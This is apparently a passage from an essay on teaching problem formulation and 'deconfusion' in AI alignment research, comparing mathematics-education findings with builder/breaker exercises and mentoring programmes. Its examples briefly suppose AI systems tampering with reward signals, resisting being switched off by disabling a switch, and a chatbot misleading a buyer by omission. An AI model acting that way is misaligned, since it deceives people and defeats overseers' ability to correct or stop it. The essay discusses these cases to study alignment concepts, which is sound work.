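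A more cautious student would apply the theorem only to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The theorem is then true, but the restriction excludes other solids that satisfy it. For example, an L-shaped block isn't convex, but it has 12 corners, 18 edges and 8 faces, and 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

Lakatos preferred to find the step where the proof fails. The proof relies on the unstated assumption that a solid's surface can be stretched flat once one face is removed. The picture frame's surface can't be, because of the hole through the middle. Lakatos adds the assumption to the theorem as a condition, so that the theorem applies only to solids that meet it.

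A different solid exposes another assumption. If a small cube sits in the middle of a large cube's top face, the shape has 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces is 3. This surface does stretch flat, but the top of the large cube is now a ring, and a line from its inner edge to its outer edge doesn't divide it into two faces. The step with the diagonals therefore fails, and the theorem also has to require faces without holes.

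Students who do this get better concepts as well as a safer theorem. They learn that holes matter, which they would not have learned by barring the picture frame. Later mathematicians found that for surfaces like these with g holes, V − E + F = 2 − 2g. The frame has one hole, so the formula gives its total of 0.

Lakatos translated Pólya's *How to Solve It* into Hungarian, and Pólya suggested the history of Euler's formula to him as a research topic. In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning*, Pólya had shown how someone might guess the formula by counting the corners, edges and faces of many solids. Lakatos starts after the class has made the guess, and asks what happens when someone finds a counterexample.

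Like Pólya's lesson on the box, though, Lakatos's dialogue is an invented model of a lesson. The students in it make arguments that real mathematicians took many decades to develop. The book shows that their method is a reasonable way to improve a definition, but it can't show that ordinary students would learn to use it.

### Real students who built definitions

Larsen and Zandieh (2008), in *Proofs and refutations in the undergraduate mathematics classroom*, looked for the same pattern in a university abstract algebra course. They adapted Lakatos's methods into a framework for studying real classes and used it to analyse an episode in which the students' work strongly resembled what Lakatos had described.

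This can happen in algebra, for example with a conjecture about groups. A group is a set with an associative operation that has a neutral element and lets you undo every step, such as the integers under addition. A subgroup is a smaller group inside it, such as the even numbers. Suppose a student conjectures that a subset of a group is a subgroup whenever combining any two of its members gives a member of the subset.

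This works for the hours 4, 8 and 12 on a clock. Adding any two gives one of the three, 12 acts as zero, and 8 undoes 4. It fails for the positive whole numbers. Adding any two gives another positive whole number, but zero and the negative numbers are missing.

The student could add more conditions to rule out the positive numbers, but she can learn something more useful by asking why the clock worked: she had assumed that the collection is finite. Because the clock has only finitely many numbers, she must eventually repeat one if she keeps adding 4, and this brings her back to 12.

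Larsen and Zandieh describe their class as an example of guided reinvention, in which a teacher chooses tasks that lead students towards concepts mathematicians already have. The students do real work, but the teacher knows which concepts they should reach. One episode can show that undergraduates can reason this way with help, but not that they would do so without a teacher or that they got better at it.

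Zandieh and Rasmussen's related 2010 study is based on an undergraduate geometry course in which students defined triangles in the plane and then on a sphere. Defining a triangle is harder on a sphere because two points usually have a short route and a long route between them along the same great circle, so "join three points" no longer specifies one triangle. Two triangles can also share two sides and the angle between them and still differ, because the third side goes the short way in one and the long way in the other. Someone who wants to keep the usual theorem that such triangles are congruent has to decide which triangles to allow.

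This is good practice in defining a concept, but again the instructor picked the concept and the surface that would cause trouble. Zandieh and Rasmussen wanted to describe how students' reasoning became more formal. They didn't compare the course with another, so their account doesn't show how much this kind of teaching helps.

Schoenfeld's 2012 paper describes a less mathematical case in which eight students had measured the width of a table and got 106.8, 107.0, 107.0, 107.5, 107.0, 107.0, 106.5 and 106.0 centimetres. Their teacher, Jim Minstrell, asked the class for the "best number" to represent the width, so they had to decide what "best" should mean. Students suggested the average and the most common value. Then one proposed giving 107 a coefficient of 4 because it appeared four times, giving 107.5 a coefficient of 1, adding everything up, and dividing by "the number of coefficients".

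The proposal is almost right, but its wording is ambiguous. If "the number of coefficients" means their sum, which is 8, the result is the ordinary average of 106.85 centimetres. If it means how many coefficients there are, which is 5, the result is about 171 centimetres, far more than any of the measurements. Students who tried both readings would find this counterexample themselves.

Minstrell had planned which three issues the class would discuss, and he had a flexible routine for handling suggestions, in which he asked students to explain their ideas and added content himself only when he needed to. Schoenfeld points out that some other teachers promise to talk about a comment like this one after class, and others immediately supply the name "weighted average", so the student never finds out that the definition still needed work.

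### Does this skill go with solving, and can people learn it?

People who are good at solving problems seem to pose better ones, at least in school mathematics. Silver and Cai also gave their students eight fairly complex problems to solve, and the better solvers had posed more mathematical problems and more complex ones. This correlation doesn't show that lessons in solving improve posing, because students who know more arithmetic will find it easier both to solve a three-step problem and to write one.

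Hayes gives some evidence that people who choose their own problems tend to have more success in research later. Between 1942 and 1979, the Westinghouse Science Talent Search selected 1,520 American high school students based on projects they had started themselves. Five of the students went on to win Nobel Prizes and two won Fields Medals. This is a remarkable record, but the judges also chose projects for their quality, and winning may have helped the students' careers. The record is even weaker evidence about whether someone who doesn't start projects could learn to.

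Students can probably learn the narrower skills. "What if not?" is a simple procedure, and a teacher can have a class using it within one lesson. Looking for the step where a proof fails is harder, but students can practise it on one theorem after another. In both cases, students start with a clear statement that their teacher knows will lead somewhere. None of these studies shows that students became better at choosing important problems, or at improving definitions without such help.

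## How is deconfusion taught in alignment research today?

Alignment researchers mostly teach deconfusion through essays about method, short exercises and mentoring. The most fully described exercise is a game with two roles, Builder and Breaker, which the alignment researcher Abram Demski explains in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). He took the game from a document about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. That document presents research as an imaginary dialogue between a Builder, who makes proposals, and a Breaker, who tries to break them.

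### How builder/breaker works

Builder proposes a plan and argues that it is safe. In a good argument, the assumptions are explicit and as few and plausible as possible, every step follows, and the conclusion is a guarantee worth having.

Breaker can attack the argument by describing a plausible case in which an assumption is false, or by finding one in which all the assumptions hold and things still go wrong. Builder then argues in more detail or adds an assumption to exclude the case.

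Breaker can raise a bad case without believing it will happen. Suppose Builder wants to train a system by rewarding good behaviour. Breaker asks what happens if the system learns to tamper with its reward signal, which researchers call wireheading. The objection is that rewards can't rule this out, because a system that wants to behave well and one that just wants high rewards can behave identically during training. Demski thinks readers can easily mistake the objection for a prediction that such systems will wirehead.

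In the original version, any counterexample counted, however improbable. Demski also allows a version with probabilities, in which Builder can state an assumption that makes the bad case unlikely. But one unlikely case may suggest many similar ones, and together they may be too likely to ignore.

Demski treats the game as cooperative. Both players want a plan that works, but Builder guards against rejecting good plans and Breaker against accepting bad ones. So Breaker should look for counterexamples that defeat as many similar proposals as possible. Objections are informal at first and become more technical as the plan improves. A fiddly technical objection is a good sign, because it suggests Breaker couldn't find a simpler one.

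As an exercise in deconfusion, Demski suggests playing the game on the whole problem of avoiding catastrophe from AI. Once the players have a vague but plausible plan, they list the terms they would have to define before anyone could judge it. They then try to define those terms and check whether the definitions depend on other confusing terms. Demski finds that words such as "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs" come up repeatedly. He recommends starting with the whole problem because a solution to one part may not fit into any overall plan.

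### Three rounds on what a goal is

Demski's examples are about safety plans, but people can play the same game with a definition. Suppose two researchers want to define what it means for a system to have a goal so that they can predict which systems would find a way around a safeguard.

**Round 1.** Builder proposes that a system has a goal if its behaviour maximises some score. Breaker's counterexample is a rock. If staying still scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the rock gets the highest possible score. Anyone can invent such a score for any behaviour, so by this definition everything has a goal. The rock is a counterexample to every definition that requires only that such a score exists. Builder could reply that a rock isn't a "system", but excluding it that way would be what Lakatos called monster-barring, and Builder and Breaker would learn nothing about goals.

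In round 2, Builder proposes that a system has a goal if it reaches the same outcome from many starting points, even after something disturbs it. This excludes the rock, which stays wherever someone puts it. Breaker gives two counterexamples. A ball in a bowl meets the definition because it rolls to the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push. But a small wall can stop the ball even when there is a gap right beside the wall, so nobody would expect it to get around a safeguard. A chess program that always loses to a much stronger one doesn't meet the definition because it never checkmates its opponent, yet it seems to have the goal of winning.

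In round 3, Builder drops the requirement of success. In this version, a system has a goal if it switches to a different action when its usual one stops working, and the new action makes the outcome more likely. The ball fails this test and the chess program passes.

Breaker then describes a robot that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. If someone blocks a corridor, the robot takes another route. But everything it has done fits "reach the cheese" and "reach the top right corner" equally well. The researchers can't tell which goal it has, so they can't predict what it will do when somebody moves the cheese. Demski's example of rewards has the same difficulty.

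Builder could respond by moving the cheese or by looking for a difference inside the robot. The players still have no definition, but they have four cases to test any new one against and a more precise question about which changes in circumstances they need to consider.

This dialogue is invented, like Pólya's lesson on the box. It goes smoothly because Breaker has counterexamples ready when they are needed, but a beginner would have to think of them.

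### When should Builder give up on an idea?

Alex Turner, whose work on power-seeking Shimi had praised, objected that the game can drive people away from good ideas. Builder may treat each speculative danger as certain and design around it, until only strange and complicated plans are left. His example was a system that first learns by imitation and then gets rewards for approaching diamonds. Breaker might say that the system could come to care about the training process instead of diamonds. Turner thought researchers should run experiments to find out which training conditions would lead to each result before they gave up on simple rewards.

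Demski replied that Builder is free to make this argument within the game. If Breaker finds an assumption that an experiment could test, Builder can run the experiment as the next move. Demski admitted he was biased against such experiments, because he didn't see how to draw confident conclusions from them about much more capable systems. Turner accepted that he was criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, not the ideal version.

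I think Turner's complaint still matters for teaching, because beginners won't play the ideal version either. Deciding whether a counterexample is fatal takes what Schoenfeld calls control. Even the mathematician Schoenfeld recorded at first rejected the idea that later worked. Demski says that stuck players should go back to ideas that had looked unpromising, but he gives no routine for deciding when to do this.

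### Practising on whole proposals

*An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) adapts the game for one person. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) In the builder phase, the person writes a plausible story about how humanity avoids extinction or disempowerment. For example, people might build an "oracle" that only makes predictions, on the grounds that a system that doesn't act in the world has no reason to act against us. In the breaker phase, the person looks for critical flaws in the story.

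The exercise includes advice for people who can't think of a proposal. They can write down what they expect to happen if somebody develops AGI. If that scenario ends badly, they can describe the failure and then look for a fix. They can also talk to an optimist. During the exercise, they are meant to rely on their own understanding, even if experts disagree with them.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on alignment for about a decade, recommends playing builder/breaker five or ten times as much as one otherwise would (*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, 2025). A beginner might break five proposals, do something else for a while, then invent one or two and break those. He prefers complete proposals to components because beginners need to learn about "shell games", in which a plan seems to work only because the difficult part is always somewhere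 else.

Benson-Tilsen advises that, after a failure, researchers draw a conclusion much broader than the evidence supports, such as "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then try to refute it. For example, someone who found a chess program too simple to be informative about minds might guess that nothing unlike a mind will be informative. He also suggests asking, "How could I have thought that faster?" This is close to Pólya's looking back, the phase teachers struggled to get students to do.

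He warns that people can ask "what even is alignment?" to avoid listening. The question is important and has no satisfactory answer, but he thinks people often ask it because the definition of alignment is the easiest assumption to question. A course that rewarded students for questioning definitions could easily encourage this.

Benson-Tilsen recommends that mentors give firm but very abstract advice. For instance, a climbing coach might tell someone to try a wider variety of methods instead of telling them where to put a foot. Pólya also wanted teachers to start with general hints, but to give more specific ones when students were stuck.

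### Shimi's checks, and his warnings about mathematics

Shimi compares deconfusion to writing a computer function that one doesn't yet know how to write. Before writing any code, a programmer can list what the function should produce for various inputs. Similarly, a researcher can begin with examples of a concept. For "goal", the list might include the chess program and exclude the rock.

Most of his signs of confusion have a counterpart in programming. For example, a researcher whose intuitions have no common core is like a programmer who can only write a separate rule for every input.

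Shimi would build a new language only when basic terms keep turning out to be missing. If only one or two are missing, the researcher can define those first. The researcher checks a definition by asking whether it fits the original intuitions and helps with the application, and checks a language by asking whether it makes the needed definitions possible.

Two months later, in August 2021, Shimi warned about moving to mathematics too soon. He describes researchers who rush to write down a formal definition and then study the definition, forgetting the idea it was supposed to capture. He had done this himself while trying to define goal-directedness, as John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed out to him. His remedies include:

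- being suspicious when a new definition feels certain;
- imagining that the definition has turned out to be wrong, and looking for where it fails;
- refusing to use any mathematics for a while;
- starting from one application and working out what it requires;
- building several simple models, preferably ones that contradict each other.

Shimi used the second of these on his own definition of goal-directedness, by looking for cases where it could barely distinguish a goal from its opposite. Wentworth added that starting from one application works only if the researcher then studies others and unifies the results. He generally doesn't expect a good definition from fewer than three applications, and compares this to locating a point on a map from several directions.

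Shimi also thinks mathematicians bring the wrong standards to deconfusion. An elegant definition is no use if it leaves out an important part of the concept, and most formal deconfusion needs only basic objects such as graphs and probability distributions. He gives this advice to people who, like him, trained in mathematics or theoretical computer science, but he tells philosophers and most social scientists to build more mathematical models.

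### Wentworth's principles and training

Wentworth similarly matches advice to people's habits. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, he singles out "Operationalize" (turn the idea into something definite enough to use) for people who stay too abstract, and "Derive the Ontology" (work out which basic concepts the subject needs) for people who settle on a makeshift definition too early.

These are cues of a kind, but they depend on the researcher's habits rather than the problem. Researchers who apply them to themselves must know accurately how they think, and someone who rushes into definitions may believe he is too abstract. A mentor who has watched him work could probably judge better.

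Wentworth also says that most new researchers should above all tackle the field's most important problems. But he expects that those who aren't already convinced will have to learn this the hard way, as he did.

In 2022 he tried out his training ideas on participants in SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. As *MATS Models* explains, he put them in teams of three, with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who both explained the work and facilitated discussion. When facilitating, the distillitator asks for examples and restates what the others have said, but doesn't steer the discussion. This is a gentler version of Schoenfeld's practice of asking groups what they were doing and why. The main difference is that a team member asks the questions, so the team doesn't have to wait for a teacher.

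Wentworth also ran a series of workshops. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, written by a participant, gives the exercises day by day so that other people can do them. The participant called the training "a very good experience" and thought the exercises had helped with some of the skills, though other researchers might emphasise different ones. Wentworth commented that many of the exercises probably needed more time than he had allowed, and that different workshops suit different people, depending mostly on what they already know.

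### Mentoring at MATS

The programme is now called Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security, or MATS. According to LessWrong's *MATS Program* page, last edited in March 2026, the programme offers mentorship, talks, workshops, research support, and connections with AI safety researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area.

*Abram Demski*, a profile on the MATS website, describes Demski's approach as primarily deconfusion research, on concepts including agency, optimization, trust and meaning. His recent work tries to clarify when people can justifiably trust AI. The profile doesn't describe how he teaches, but someone who worked with him would presumably learn deconfusion much as an apprentice does, by helping with questions like this.

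*MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* describes a programme in which 60 participants worked with 15 mentors for three months. On average, participants rated their mentors 8 out of 10 and their likelihood of recommending MATS 8.9 out of 10. These ratings cover the whole programme, so they don't show how well anyone learned deconfusion.

### How the methods compare

The research on mathematics teaching suggests three questions to ask about each method.

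| Method | Does it name a strategy? | Does it say when to use it? | Does it train people to check and change course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder/breaker (Demski) | Yes: propose, find a counterexample, repair | Partly: start with the whole problem, and get more technical as the plan improves | It trains checking, but leaves players to decide when to drop an idea |
| Repeated practice (Benson-Tilsen) | Yes: break many complete proposals, then generalise | Yes, in outline: at the start, and after each failure | Yes, if people actually do the practice |
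| Definitions, languages and translations (Shimi) | Yes, several | Partly: for example, build a language when terms keep turning out to be missing | It gives checks, but no set practice in using them |
| Principles and teams (Wentworth) | Yes, several | Partly: it depends on the researcher's habits | Yes, through a teammate's questions |

All four name strategies, as Pólya did, but they are weaker on when to use each one. Few of their cues are as easy to recognise as a letter n in a mathematics problem. Builder/breaker has the advantage of making checking part of the procedure, so a player can't easily work for twenty minutes without anyone asking whether the idea is any good.

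These writers offer personal experience and examples as evidence, and several are frank about this. Benson-Tilsen says his advice comes without evidence or justification, and that he has mentored people "with unknown success". The 2023 exercise comes with a note that its author is confident in the underlying idea but less so in the details. Shimi wrote that his account "hasn't paid enough rent yet" to count as a definition of deconfusion. He had meant to call the essay "Deconfusing 'Deconfusion'", but changed the title after talking to Soares, because his account hadn't yet made deconfusion any easier to do. He hoped it would eventually lead to a sort of textbook, but said he was still far from writing one.

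LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page, last edited in May 2026, lists 36 posts, including definitions, research agendas and a few pieces on method, such as Wentworth's 2020 set of exercises on "comprehensive information gathering". None of the titles suggests a study of whether people who practised a method became better at deconfusion, though a post may contain one that its title doesn't mention, or one may have appeared elsewhere. Schoenfeld's experiment had only seven students, but it included a comparison group and a test before and after.

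## What does the mathematics evidence predict for teaching problem formulation in alignment theory?

None of the mathematics studies measured deconfusion, so each prediction assumes that a finding from mathematics also holds in alignment theory, which it may not because the two fields differ. The percentages are rough judgements of how likely each prediction is to be right.

### A list of maxims will change little by itself

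If a training programme hands out a page of advice such as "find a concrete example", "define your terms" and "look for a counterexample", most trainees will be working in much the same way as before three months later, when nobody is prompting them. This is the most likely of the five predictions, at about 85%.

Teachers tried to pass on Pólya's heuristics for more than a decade with weak results, and some students in Schoenfeld's 1979 experiment ignored a list that was in front of them. Pólya himself didn't expect much from maxims. In 1925 he and Gábor Szegő included some aphorisms about method in a collection of hard problems. In the preface, which Schoenfeld quotes, they write that a reader must have such rules "assimilated into one's flesh and blood". They thought solving challenging problems independently would help far more than reading the aphorisms.

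The prediction assumes that trainees already know the advice but fail to use it at the right moment. That's plausible for "find a concrete example", which nearly everyone with a science degree has heard. It's less plausible for Demski's procedure of listing the terms a plan depends on and then trying to define them. A list of unfamiliar procedures might therefore help trainees more than a list of familiar ones.

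The prediction could also be wrong for skilled trainees. Someone with a doctorate in mathematics might know from experience how to fill in the details of advice about examples. But Schoenfeld's Berkeley students were strong too, and most of them still had to be taught basic strategies.

### Each maxim needs several versions, each with a cue

Trainees will use a maxim more often and more effectively if a teacher splits it into specific versions and teaches a cue for each (about 65% likely). "Consider special cases" covers at least three strategies, and Schoenfeld cites Edward Silver's finding that "exploiting related problems" is also much more complicated than it looks.

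"Find a concrete example" can be split in the same way:

| Cue | Version of the maxim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A definition relies on a broad word, and nobody has named anything it applies to | List some clear cases, some clear non-cases and a doubtful one | For "agent": a person, a stone and an ant colony |
| Somebody claims that every system of some kind will do a certain thing | Invent the smallest system the claim covers, and work out what it does | For "any system with a goal will resist being switched off": a machine with a ten-minute task |
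| Two people keep disagreeing about a word and can't find the point at issue | Find a case where their two meanings give different answers | For "honest": a chatbot selling a used car |

The machine in the second row scores 1 point for every minute it runs, for up to ten minutes, but someone will switch it off after five. It can spend one minute disabling the switch, during which it scores nothing. It scores 5 if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables it, so a machine that maximises this score does resist.

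Now suppose the machine scores a single point for printing an answer, which takes three minutes. It can finish before the five minutes are up whether or not it touches the switch, so resisting would not raise its score. The claim is false as stated, and a better version would have to add that being switched off leaves the system worse off.

In the third row, one person calls a system honest if it never states a falsehood, and the other if it never leaves anyone with a false belief. The chatbot truthfully tells a buyer that the car passed its inspection, but doesn't mention that it crashed a week later. Only the first person would call the chatbot honest.

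An example that suits one cue is little use for another. The ant colony example won't help settle the argument about honesty, nor will the car example show whether machines resist being switched off. A trainee who knew only the general maxim might try the wrong sort of example and conclude that examples don't help.

Trainees would need to practice using these versions, because a table won't teach them any better than a list would. Schoenfeld thought Heller and Hungate's advice for teaching routine science and mathematics problems also suited heuristics. They recommended making hidden steps explicit, getting students to talk about them, and guiding their practice. A trainee would use each version on several questions with someone watching, then work on questions that need different versions.

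All this assumes that muddled questions have cues a person can recognise. In mathematics, a cue such as the letter n is printed in the problem. The cues in the table come mostly from what people say about a problem, such as a sweeping claim or a stalled argument, and are harder to notice in one's own work. Shimi's signs of confusion are a good place to look for more cues.

The most serious obstacle is the lack of think-aloud records of experts doing deconfusion. Schoenfeld could record a mathematician at work and see where each idea led. Anyone studying deconfusion must rely on finished essays and recollections, which leave out most of what the researchers tried. So the three versions in the table are guesses, and there is perhaps a 30% chance that they are the right three.

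### A mentor's questions will help, but only after months

If a mentor keeps asking trainees exactly what they are doing, why, and how it will help them, there is about a 70% chance that they will spend less time on approaches they haven't examined. The chance that they will also develop better concepts is closer to 40%, because trainees who drop a bad approach may still not find a good one.

Such pursuits became much rarer in Schoenfeld's course, but only after most of a semester, and trainees would probably need longer. Schoenfeld could stop and question a group at any point in a class, while a mentor who sees a trainee once a week can do so only about 13 times in three months. A teammate who asked the same questions every day, as in Wentworth's teams of three, would make up for much of that gap.

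This carries over only if the habit of not checking is much the same over twenty minutes as over three months, and nobody knows whether it is. Schoenfeld concedes that researchers lack a good model of what control is and don't know whether it depends on the subject. Some reasons for not checking also arise only in long projects. For instance, a trainee may have promised a funder results, or may not want to admit that two months of work were wasted.

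The prediction could fail entirely if the aim changes during the work. "How does it help you?" is a fair question for a student who knows what she's trying to find. Someone exploring what "goal" should mean may have no better answer than "it might show me that I'm asking the wrong question", which can be a good reason to continue. A mentor who demanded a definite use for everything would stop good exploration as well as bad. The art students who explored most before drawing tended to produce the drawings judges found most original.

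The mentor could instead ask, "What do you expect to know next week that you don't know now?" A trainee can answer this without a fixed goal, but she still has to think about whether to continue.

### Gains will stay close to what trainees practise

Three months of work on what "agency" means will make a trainee better at that question and at closely related ones, such as what counts as a goal. It will help much less with a question about when people can justifiably trust an AI system. Trainees who know more of the relevant mathematics or philosophy will gain more from the work. I am about 75% confident in these predictions.

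Doubts about transfer are old. Edward Thorndike's research, which Schoenfeld dates to around 1901, discredited the idea that mathematics exercises the mind and so improves reasoning in general. Much later, Lester and colleagues concluded that students develop control along with their understanding of a subject. Programmes that taught young children metacognition had much smaller effects on standardised tests than on the researchers' own tests.

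The most encouraging case for wider transfer is a geometry course about definitions, which Harold Fawcett taught for two years at Ohio State's laboratory school in the 1930s. Schoenfeld calls Fawcett's account of the course a classic. Fawcett wanted students to reason the same way outside mathematics, and he believed a teacher had to make that connection explicit.

He began with everyday cases. The school gave an award for the best teacher, and many students favoured the librarian, so they had to ask whether a librarian is a teacher. After discussions like this, he asked the class to define "adjacent angles". Their proposals went as follows:

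- *Angles that share a side.* This fails because two angles of a triangle share a side but are at different corners.
- *Angles that share a vertex*, the point where their sides meet. This fails because there can be a gap between them.
- *Angles that share both.* Many students supported this one, but a small angle can lie inside a larger one and share both a side and the vertex.

The class then agreed on a correct definition, which has to exclude angles that overlap. This exercise is very close to builder/breaker, with the advantage that students had first seen why definitions matter in ordinary life. Schoenfeld's description includes no measure of how the students reasoned outside geometry, so Fawcett's course is a good model for a lesson but weak evidence of transfer.

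The prediction also assumes that topics in alignment theory are as separate as topics in school mathematics, but they may not be. Demski finds that "optimization", "agent" and "values" come up wherever he starts. If he is right, practice on one topic is partly practice on the others, and gains would spread further than they do in mathematics.

### Trainees who trust the question won't change it

The children who calculated a ship captain's age from the number of sheep and goats apparently assumed that a teacher's question has an answer. A trainee who assumes that her mentor's question is well posed has about an 80% chance of making a more sophisticated version of the same mistake, trying one answer after another without examining the question. There is about an even chance that most newcomers make this assumption.

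Expertise may make the mistake more likely. Chess masters who were briefly shown a position that was almost a standard one often set up the standard position instead, because, Schoenfeld explains, they expected to see it. Similarly, a trainee who is good at statistics might read "How should an AI system learn what people value?" as a problem of estimating an unknown quantity. She could do excellent work on it without asking whether people have settled values to estimate.

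The applied mathematician Henry Pollak had the opposite habit. He noticed that express checkout lanes in his home town allowed 6, 8 or 10 items, depending on the shop, and that the limit ranged from 5 to 15 across the country. Plenty of other shoppers had seen the same signs, but Pollak concluded that nobody understood what the number should be, and asked how many items a lane should allow.

Even Pollak's question needs more work, because it doesn't specify what the lane is for. A shop that wants the shortest average wait might choose a different limit from one that wants nobody with a single item to wait more than three minutes.

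If belief is the obstacle, telling trainees to question how a problem is posed is unlikely to be enough, since students form their beliefs from what they do in class. Fawcett gave his students a parallelogram and asked which properties they were willing to accept, and why. He never asked them to prove a result he had stated. At Grenoble, Daniel Alibert and his colleagues introduced calculus topics through physical problems, such as the gravitational pull of a stick on a marble, and the class worked out for itself what the mathematical problem was. Schoenfeld quotes Alibert's report that by the end the students' "school" view of mathematics had almost disappeared. Randi Engle reviewed the best-known classrooms of this kind and, according to Schoenfeld's summary, also found that students helped to frame the questions.

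The prediction depends on people carrying this belief from coursework into research, even after they are warned about it. Newcomers to alignment theory read early on that its questions are confused, so they may not keep the belief. Some may instead question everything, a habit Benson-Tilsen described as a way to avoid listening. The prediction would then be true but apply to few people.

### How the differences between the fields push the predictions

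| Difference | Makes more likely | Makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| There is no answer key | Maxims change little | Split maxims help; a mentor's questions help |
| Problems last months | Gains stay close to practice | Split maxims help |
| The goal moves during the work | None of the five | A mentor's questions help |
| Experts disagree about whether a concept has improved | Maxims seem to change little; gains seem to stay close to practice | Split maxims seem to help; a mentor's questions seem to help |
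| Nobody has recorded experts thinking aloud | None of the five | Split maxims help; a mentor's questions help |
| Trainees already solve problems well | Trusted questions stay unchanged | Maxims change little |

Alignment trainees get little feedback because their problems have no answer key. A mathematics student learns a cue partly by finding out whether the strategy solved the problem. An alignment trainee who has used an example to improve a definition may not find out for years whether the definition was any good, so she can't easily tell a reliable cue from an unreliable one. She also doesn't find out what she lost by ignoring a maxim.

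Hugh Burkhardt, whom Schoenfeld quotes, warned that teaching problem solving is hard on teachers personally, because they often don't know the answer and need confidence and experience to work well without it. A mentor in deconfusion faces this difficulty more often than a mathematics teacher does, because the mentor almost never knows the answer.

Problems in alignment theory take so long that trainees get little practice. Students in the 1979 experiment worked on 20 practice problems in two weeks. If a muddled question takes four months, 20 of them take more than six years. A trainee will meet each cue rarely and work on few topics, unless a course uses shorter exercises, such as finding a flaw in a proposal in an afternoon. But long projects give people time to go back to a list of maxims when they are stuck, which slightly weakens the prediction that lists do nothing.

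A moving goal matters mostly because a mentor can no longer tell whether a month's work was useful by asking what it contributed. It also makes it riskier to assume the question is well posed. A student who never doubts her geometry problems loses very little, since nearly all of them are well posed.

Expert disagreement affects what anyone can observe. Gödel found Church's definition of calculability thoroughly unsatisfactory and Turing's convincing, though both describe the same functions. If experts can disagree about a famous success, they will disagree far more about a trainee's first attempt.

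Random disagreement among judges shrinks a measured effect, multiplying it by the square root of their agreement coefficient. For the judges of the art students' drawings, that coefficient was 0.31 for a single judge and 0.69 for the panel's combined ratings. If judges of concepts agreed as little, a real improvement of 0.5 standard deviations would look like 0.28 to a single judge and 0.42 to the whole panel. This would tend to make predictions of little change look right and predictions of improvement look wrong, whatever the truth.

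Disagreement can also be useful in teaching. Nicolas Balacheff gave groups of seventh-graders copies of the same triangle and asked for the sum of its angles. Their answers ranged from about 100° to 300°, and according to Schoenfeld, they kept working until they agreed. But the students could settle their disagreement by measuring again, while two researchers who define "agent" differently have nothing to measure that would settle theirs.

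The lack of recordings affects mentoring as well as cues, because mentors don't know how long good researchers normally stay with a failing idea. The trainees' existing skill makes a bare list of maxims more useful to them, but years of success on set problems may also have taught them to trust the questions they are given.

### What the rival theories predict

Sweller and colleagues would probably not start by asking beginners to search for a better concept, because on their theory the search gives beginners too much to keep in mind. Schoenfeld cites George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, which is why hardly anyone can multiply 637 by 829 in their head. Someone defining "goal" has to keep track of several intuitions, a draft definition, the cases it must fit and the purpose it must serve.

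They would therefore have trainees study worked cases of past deconfusion. A case about Turing could set out Hilbert's question, Church's definition and Gödel's objection, then explain why Turing thought about a clerk with squared paper. But worked examples in algebra helped students only with problems of the same structure, and nobody knows whether past successes in deconfusion share a structure that a trainee could learn.

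People who favour apprenticeship would have trainees work beside a researcher for a long time, with little explicit instruction. Schoenfeld quotes Lauren Resnick's view that becoming a good thinker in any field may depend as much on acquiring habits and dispositions as on particular skills. He also describes Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger's idea that newcomers begin at the edge of a community and pick up its language and outlook as they become more involved. In 1992 he thought this might prove to be one of the most important subjects in the field, but the evidence was a few case studies.

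Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, recommend something similar for mathematicians, now that AI systems can produce research results. They want graduate education to rely more on discussion, mentoring, collaborative work and oral examinations, and less on papers alone.

These approaches can be combined, and Schoenfeld's own course had elements of all three. But they predict different results in some situations:

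| Situation | Strategies with cues and a mentor's questions | Worked cases | Apprenticeship |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a month, trainees get a question that resembles a famous past case | Some improvement | The most improvement | Little improvement |
| After a month, they get a question unlike any past case | Some improvement, if they recognise a cue | Little improvement | Little improvement |
| For a year, they work with a mentor who never explains a method | Less improvement than with explanations | Slow and patchy improvement | About as much improvement as with explanations |
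| They have to choose which question is worth a year's work | Little improvement | Little improvement | The most improvement |
| They already have years of experience in the field | Some improvement | Little improvement, since they know the patterns | Continued improvement |

On present evidence, worked cases should come with notes that name the strategy, as in the 1979 experiment and the Hannover version. There is no comparable test of apprenticeship without explanation.

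Apprenticeship is also more likely than the other methods to pass on a mentor's confusions along with the mentor's outlook. In a field where experts disagree, the student may not find out which of the ideas she absorbed are confused. Working with several mentors who disagree with each other would help.

### What AI problem solvers change

AI systems can now solve very hard problems that people have posed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, while working with the company's model Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. According to Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* (2026), human mathematicians are expected to need some time before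 they are satisfied that the proof is correct.

People still choose most of the questions. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that people set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that very little of its AI agents' output was high-level planning. A follow-up report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that by October agents were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI systems with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

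This gap may not last. Hall and Myers also cite an analysis claiming that AI systems' ability to direct their own research has doubled every three months since the end of 2025 and has already passed the level set by human experts. The AI Scientist, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026), generates its own research ideas. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop, though this is a low bar because the workshop accepts 70% of submissions.

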